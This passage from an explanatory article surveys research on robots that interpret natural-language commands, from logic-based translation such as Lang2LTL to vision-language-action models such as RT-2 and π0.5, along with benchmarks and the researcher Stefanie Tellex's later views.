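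Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language, with up to 4.7 times less data. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two movements. They also tested the method on a real arm, using 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by moving the arm by hand. Shipps (2026), in *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, gives the example of a robot that brings coffee during a video call without getting too close to the caller or the laptop. Someone has to demonstrate this requirement, even though the caller doesn't have to state it. The robot also can't learn to account for anything the 19 numbers don't describe, such as a wet floor.

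The second system, FLEX, can add things to the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that scores a path by adding up weighted features, such as its distance from a laptop. A person watches the robot's current path and types a correction. A language model then edits the features in three steps. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it might:

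- add distance from the laptop as a new feature and write the code to measure it;
- generalise the feature from laptops to all electronics;
- mask a feature that has nothing to do with the request, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The person's words determine which features count, and demonstrations then set how much weight each feature gets. The generalising step goes beyond what the person said. Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, explains in Chu (2026), *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, that language models were trained on many accounts of people ruining phones and computers with liquid. The robot therefore keeps the coffee away from a nearby phone as well.

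The researchers compared FLEX with simpler methods in small simulated worlds. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst:

| Method | Correction needs only generalising | Correction needs all three edits |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| One request to the language model for a new feature list | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Masking features from a full list | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Adding features only | 0.59 | 0.69 |

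Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm over five rounds with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intent, but the differences in ease of use were not significant. The researchers, not the participants, had set the preference beforehand, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee, and they showed participants the path the robot should have taken. This makes the methods easy to compare, but it tests the kind of preference that a language model is most likely to guess.

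*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also ignores the strength of a correction, so "stay even further away" has no effect on the weights. In the kitchen example, FLEX could add the wet floor once the person saw the planned route and objected, but until then the robot would have no reason to take the detour. A person who wanted their coffee right beside their phone would have to correct the robot for being too careful. Neither MIT system asks before acting on a guess like this, although the calculation in FETCH-POMDP shows how a robot could decide when a question is worth the interruption.

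## The open problems and what has become of them

Tellex and colleagues end their review with a page of open questions and raise others earlier. They wanted to combine the precision of logic with the flexibility of learning. They also wanted untrained users to be able to command robots without needing ever-larger sets of labelled examples. They had no good way to ground descriptions such as "a nice view", and they thought language had to connect to every part of a robot, from its cameras to the way it recovers from mistakes.

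### Joining logic and learning

In 2020, formal methods could represent pronouns, abstract objects and commands about something already under way. Statistical methods mostly handled concrete nouns and simple commands, which were easier to learn. Tellex and colleagues expected learning systems to adopt the richer representations as they matured.

The obstacle was a shortage of training data. Translation software learns from huge collections of paired sentences, but Cohen and colleagues point out that English commands paired with logical formulas are scarce. In her August 2020 lecture, Tellex described her group's newest system, which learned instead from commands paired with the paths a robot had followed and inferred the formulas itself.

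Large language models made the translation much easier, because they need only a few examples or a little extra training. Lang2LTL, which Jason Xinyu Liu, Tellex and others published in 2023, uses them in stages. Take the command "Go to the pharmacy on Main Street, but visit the bank first":

1. A language model picks out the referring expressions, "the pharmacy on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The program turns each expression into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and finds the place on the robot's map whose description has the most similar numbers.
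3. It replaces the expressions with letters, which gives "Go to A, but visit B first".
4. A second language model translates this into temporal logic, and the program puts the places back in.

The result might be:

♦A ∧ (¬A U B)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robot must eventually reach the pharmacy and must stay away from it until it has been to the bank. The translator receives letters instead of place names, so it can work in a city for which nobody has collected commands. Liu and his co-workers tested the system on maps of 21 cities, and a real robot used it to follow 52 commands in two indoor environments.

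The example also shows how a translation can go wrong. The formula ♦(B ∧ ♦A) is also a plausible reading, but it lets the robot visit the pharmacy before the bank, as long as it returns to the pharmacy afterward. The planner's guarantee doesn't cover the choice between the two formulas.

ConformalNL2LTL, a 2025 system by Jun Wang and Yiannis Kantaros, addresses this weakness. It builds the formula piece by piece, asking a language model a question at each step and measuring how uncertain the answers are. The designers set a confidence threshold by first running it on commands whose correct formulas they know. The system continues if only one answer passes the threshold and asks for help if several do. A user can require that, say, 95% of translations be correct, and the method meets that rate on average, provided new commands resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which is hard to expect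 of untrained users. Still, none of the temporal-logic systems in the review offered such a guarantee for the translation step.

Cohen and colleagues place robot systems on a spectrum. At one end, software translates language into a formal representation. At the other, a neural network converts words and images into embeddings (long lists of numbers) and from these directly into movement. Each end gives something up:

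| | Formal representation | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Often needs less | Needs a lot |
| Range of meanings | Only what the designers' symbols can express | Potentially much wider |
| Checking | Software can verify a plan or show how it fails | Safety guarantees are hard to give |
| Long tasks | A planner can chain the steps | Chaining learned behaviours is difficult |

Many systems sit between the two. SayCan, from Google in 2022, gives a language model a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and chooses the next one by multiplying two numbers:

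score = how likely the language model finds the skill as a next step × how likely the skill is to succeed from here

Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model might give "pick up the mop" 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.4. If there is no mop in sight, the chance of successfully picking one up might be 0.1, against 0.9 for the sponge. Multiplying each pair of numbers gives 0.06 for the mop and 0.36 for the sponge, so the robot picks up the sponge. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and carried it out for 74%.

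Cohen and colleagues complain that the designers of systems like SayCan give little attention to the formal language these systems use, despite its importance. In SayCan this language is only a list of skills, and the robot can't do anything that isn't on the list, however well the language model interprets the request. They argue that, with translation now fairly easy, researchers should focus more on which formal language to use, where it comes from and how it is linked to the robot's surroundings (the grounding problem again).

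### Untrained users and unfamiliar homes

Untrained users are difficult for robots to understand because they phrase the same request in many ways. Tellex's group showed people a short clip of a forklift putting a pallet on a trailer and collected 50 to 100 commands for it. Tellex reports that no two were the same and that few or none were wrong. The commands ranged from a short phrase to something close to a computer program.

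The most ambitious attempt to handle this variety is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. For one such model, RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind took a model that had already learned to answer questions about images from the web and trained it further on robot demonstrations, with the movements written as text. Each component of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves forward or how much it turns, has its range divided into 256 steps, so a whole movement becomes a short string of numbers. The model predicts this string much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The robot carries out the movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

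RT-2 has no parser, logical formula or separate world model, so it lacks most of the components in the review's diagram. This design lets knowledge from the web affect what the robot does. Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training.

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The wheeled, two-armed robots put dishes in sinks, cleared up laundry and made beds. π0.5 first writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it. The training data included about 400 hours of demonstrations from this kind of robot in roughly 100 homes, but most of it came from other robots, other tasks and the web.

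They also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new place as a model trained in that place. Without the web data, the model was worse at finding kinds of objects that weren't in the robot demonstrations. Tellex and colleagues had left open how a robot could learn a general idea such as "landmark" when its training data contain only butterflies. Training on many more homes and pictures seems to be a large part of the answer.

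Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. LIBERO-Plus is a robustness test built on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks on which several models had scored around 95%. It changes one thing at a time, including the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera or the starting position pushed success below 30%. Rewording the instruction had little effect, but further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether, so this result doesn't show that they can handle the varied wording of untrained users. The models had probably learned which task went with which scene.

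A robot that ignores language can pass a test unless the test includes scenes where different instructions call for different actions. Without such scenes, a high success rate is poor evidence of understanding. G³ at least had to use the words in its instructions, because it relied on a parser and hand-written features.

Tellex and colleagues also predicted that deep learning would need less and less supervision. This is true of a new task in a new home, for which π0.5 may need no extra demonstrations, but the total amount of supervision used in training has grown. Researchers trained G³ on part of a set of 285 commands, while RT-2's robot data included about 130,000 demonstrations, which 13 robots took 17 months to collect.

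### Pyramids, bottle caps and cornbread

A robot needs background knowledge to understand some of the review's hard descriptions, such as the pyramid "like the pharaohs lived in". Training on web data helps a lot with this. When RT-2's designers asked it to pick up "the extinct animal", it picked up a toy dinosaur, although no robot demonstration had taught it that phrase.

A bottle and its cap are harder because "the bottle" only sometimes includes the cap. LERF-TOGO, a 2023 system from the University of California, Berkeley, finds parts of objects from a description. The robot photographs a scene from many angles and builds a three-dimensional model that stores an embedding for every point, which can be compared with words. It finds the object first and then looks for the part within it, because a search for "handle" alone would turn up every handle on the table. In tests with 31 objects,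 it chose a grasp on the correct part in 81% of trials and completed the grasp in 69%. The user named both the object and the part, so the robot didn't have to work out whether "pass me the bottle" includes the cap, which depends on what the person is about to do.

A robot that tries to ground every noun in a recipe before it starts will find flour and eggs but no batter, because the batter doesn't exist yet. A vision-language-action model avoids this problem by taking a new image at every step, so it doesn't need to find the batter until someone has mixed it. A planner can also handle it if its symbols allow an action to create an object. In 2024, Naoaki Kanazawa and colleagues at the University of Tokyo presented a system that uses a language model to turn a recipe into a formal planning problem. A two-armed robot then cooks from the resulting plan.

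The same laboratory has worked on instructions such as "cook until the cornbread is brown". Kento Kawaharazuka and colleagues used a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. For melting butter, they compare each new picture with several sentences about solid and melted butter, and combine the scores:

state = w₁ × match with sentence 1 + w₂ × match with sentence 2 + …

The program adjusts the weights (the ws) until the total follows an S-shaped curve over time, low before the change and high after it. The robot can then stop when the total crosses a threshold, without needing a separate melted-butter detector trained on thousands of labelled photographs. The method worked for boiling water, melting butter, cooking eggs and frying onions. Browning cornbread is the same kind of gradual visible change, though an oven door makes it harder to see.

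"A nice view" is still the strangest of these examples. Software can predict how highly people will rate a picture. In 2022 the non-profit LAION trained a simple predictor on human ratings and used it to sort web images. Such a score reflects the raters' average taste, but the person who wrote the directions had one set of windows in mind. A robot that looked for the highest-scoring view in the building might go to the roof instead. It would do better to infer that people who mention a view indoors usually mean a window, and language models have this kind of everyday knowledge.

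### Language in every part of the robot

The review's last paragraphs explain why all this is so hard. People can describe any part of a robot or its surroundings in as much detail as they like, so language has to connect to every part of the robot. Tellex and colleagues call this the "power and challenge" of language in the published version, having called it the "power and terror" in the preprint.

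Tellex gives an example in her lecture that makes "terror" seem reasonable. Someone tells a robot to pick up a speck of dust from the floor. The robot now needs a way to detect specks of dust, but tracking every speck beforehand would have exhausted its computing power. She then holds up a pack of batteries with tape around it and talks about peeling the tape from one corner. The corner wasn't a separate object to the robot until she mentioned it, and now the robot has to find and grasp it.

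In the review's diagram, perception fills in the world model and language is then used to search it. The speck of dust example shows that language also has to guide perception. Open-vocabulary detectors now do part of this by taking a phrase along with an image and looking for whatever the phrase describes, so nobody has to choose the list of objects beforehand. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, outlines everything in a picture that matches a short noun phrase. On a benchmark with more than 200,000 concepts, it reached 75–80% of human performance.

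However, a detector can only find what is in the image. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across covers about 3.5 metres of floor from three metres away, or 1.8 millimetres per pixel. A speck half a millimetre wide would span less than a third of a pixel's width. The robot would have to drive closer and look again, so it should use the word "speck" to plan its movements before using it to guide the detector.

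Spoken commands raise problems that typed ones avoid. Speech, language and robotics researchers discussed them at a US National Science Foundation workshop, and Matthew Marge and colleagues, including Tellex and Matuszek, published its report in November 2020. They judged that robots' ability to converse aloud was still very limited, and they made recommendations on eight themes. They said robots needed to track several interpretations at once, combine speech with gaze, gesture, posture and motion, and respond in real time. If someone says "not that one" while a robot arm is moving, the robot needs to respond within a second or so, because even a perfect transcript is of little use five seconds later. Speech software also needed access to the robot's information about the objects, people and sources of noise around it.

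Robots have clearly improved at responding to corrections. Hi Robot, which Physical Intelligence described in 2025, uses one model to turn images of the scene and the person's words into a short command, and another to turn that command into movements. If someone says "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table, the first model can issue a new command and the robot puts the object back. The furniture robots in the review had no comparable system, and could not handle a question in reply to their request.

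The person still has to notice the mistake. In her lecture, Tellex wanted robots that expect things to go wrong and have a model of what should have happened, so that they can detect a failure themselves. She also wanted a robot to ask which truck is meant if it is told to "put the metal crate on the truck" in a warehouse with two. Hi Robot also converts speech into text before passing it to its model. This loses the speaker's tone and much of the timing, both of which the workshop wanted robots to use.

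### The forecast and Tellex's later views

Tellex and colleagues forecast that combining semantic structures from formal methods with deep learning would produce a new generation of robots that understood sophisticated commands from untrained users. Lang2LTL and the Tokyo cooking robot fit this description well, and systems in which a language model writes code for a robot fit it more loosely. Masked IRL and FLEX also keep an explicit reward that a person can inspect.

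RT-2 and π0.5 don't fit the forecast, because they drop the logic and rely on far more data. π0.5 has an intermediate step that a person can read, but it is an English phrase, and no software can prove that the robot's movements satisfy it. The forecast was right about one successful line of research but missed the one that removed most of the structure. That isn't surprising, since neural networks had a limited role in robots at the time.

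"The language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck," Tellex told Scientific American in 2024, as quoted in Vocal's *ROBOTS WITH AI ALSO NEED PHYSICAL INTELLIGENCE*. Her comparison of language models to calculators comes from "Elephants Don't Write Sonnets", a book chapter she wrote with the roboticist David Watkins. Brown University's *Substack*, which announces the pair's blog *What to Tell the Robot*, describes robotics as the grand challenge of AI. Her own interest, though, began with text-only conversation. Hutson's *Hi, robot* recounts that Tellex, at 10 or 12, typed in the code for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was fascinated that a computer could talk to her.

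Tellex uses language models despite her doubts about them. *The First Hit Is Free* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude wrote out mathematics that she had been trying to get a student to do for more than ten years, and then implemented the algorithm. While updating an old robot dog's software, Claude kept changing the wrong files until she redirected it, but the job still went much faster than it would have without help. She also asked it for research ideas based on her laboratory's recent papers, but reports that the ideas "were terrible!" She attributes her success with Claude to the many hours she had already spent working beside robots. *Go Find Your Robot* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) advises prospective students to get this kind of experience, and notes that cheap robots now let people do so outside a university.

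The announcement lists safety among the blog's subjects, but neither of these posts discusses what a robot should refuse to do or how to keep one from hurting someone. The closest they come is Tellex and Watkins's rule for their own writing, which is to use AI freely and take full responsibility for the result. That rule works for a blog post because they can read it before publishing, but the owner of a robot carrying hot soup has much less time to check what it is about to do.

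RT-2 is the best case against Tellex's view that language models are only calculators for words. Training on text and pictures nearly doubled a robot arm's success rate in unfamiliar conditions, and it shouldn't have helped much if that view were right. The developers of general robot models can accept that a chatbot lacks a body and still argue that the same kind of network will learn physical skills from enough physical data. The results with 100 homes support them, since performance in new places rose as they added homes, without any new theory of meaning.

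RT-2 also provides evidence for the other side. Its designers reported that web training helped the robot choose objects and apply its skills in new situations, but didn't teach it any new movements. It could identify the extinct animal because of what people had written about dinosaurs, but it could pick up the toy only because people had shown robots how to grasp things. These results fit fairly well with Tellex's claim that conversation alone is a poor test of intelligence. They fit less well with her description of the models as calculators, which doesn't explain why the models' knowledge was so useful once they had an arm to control.
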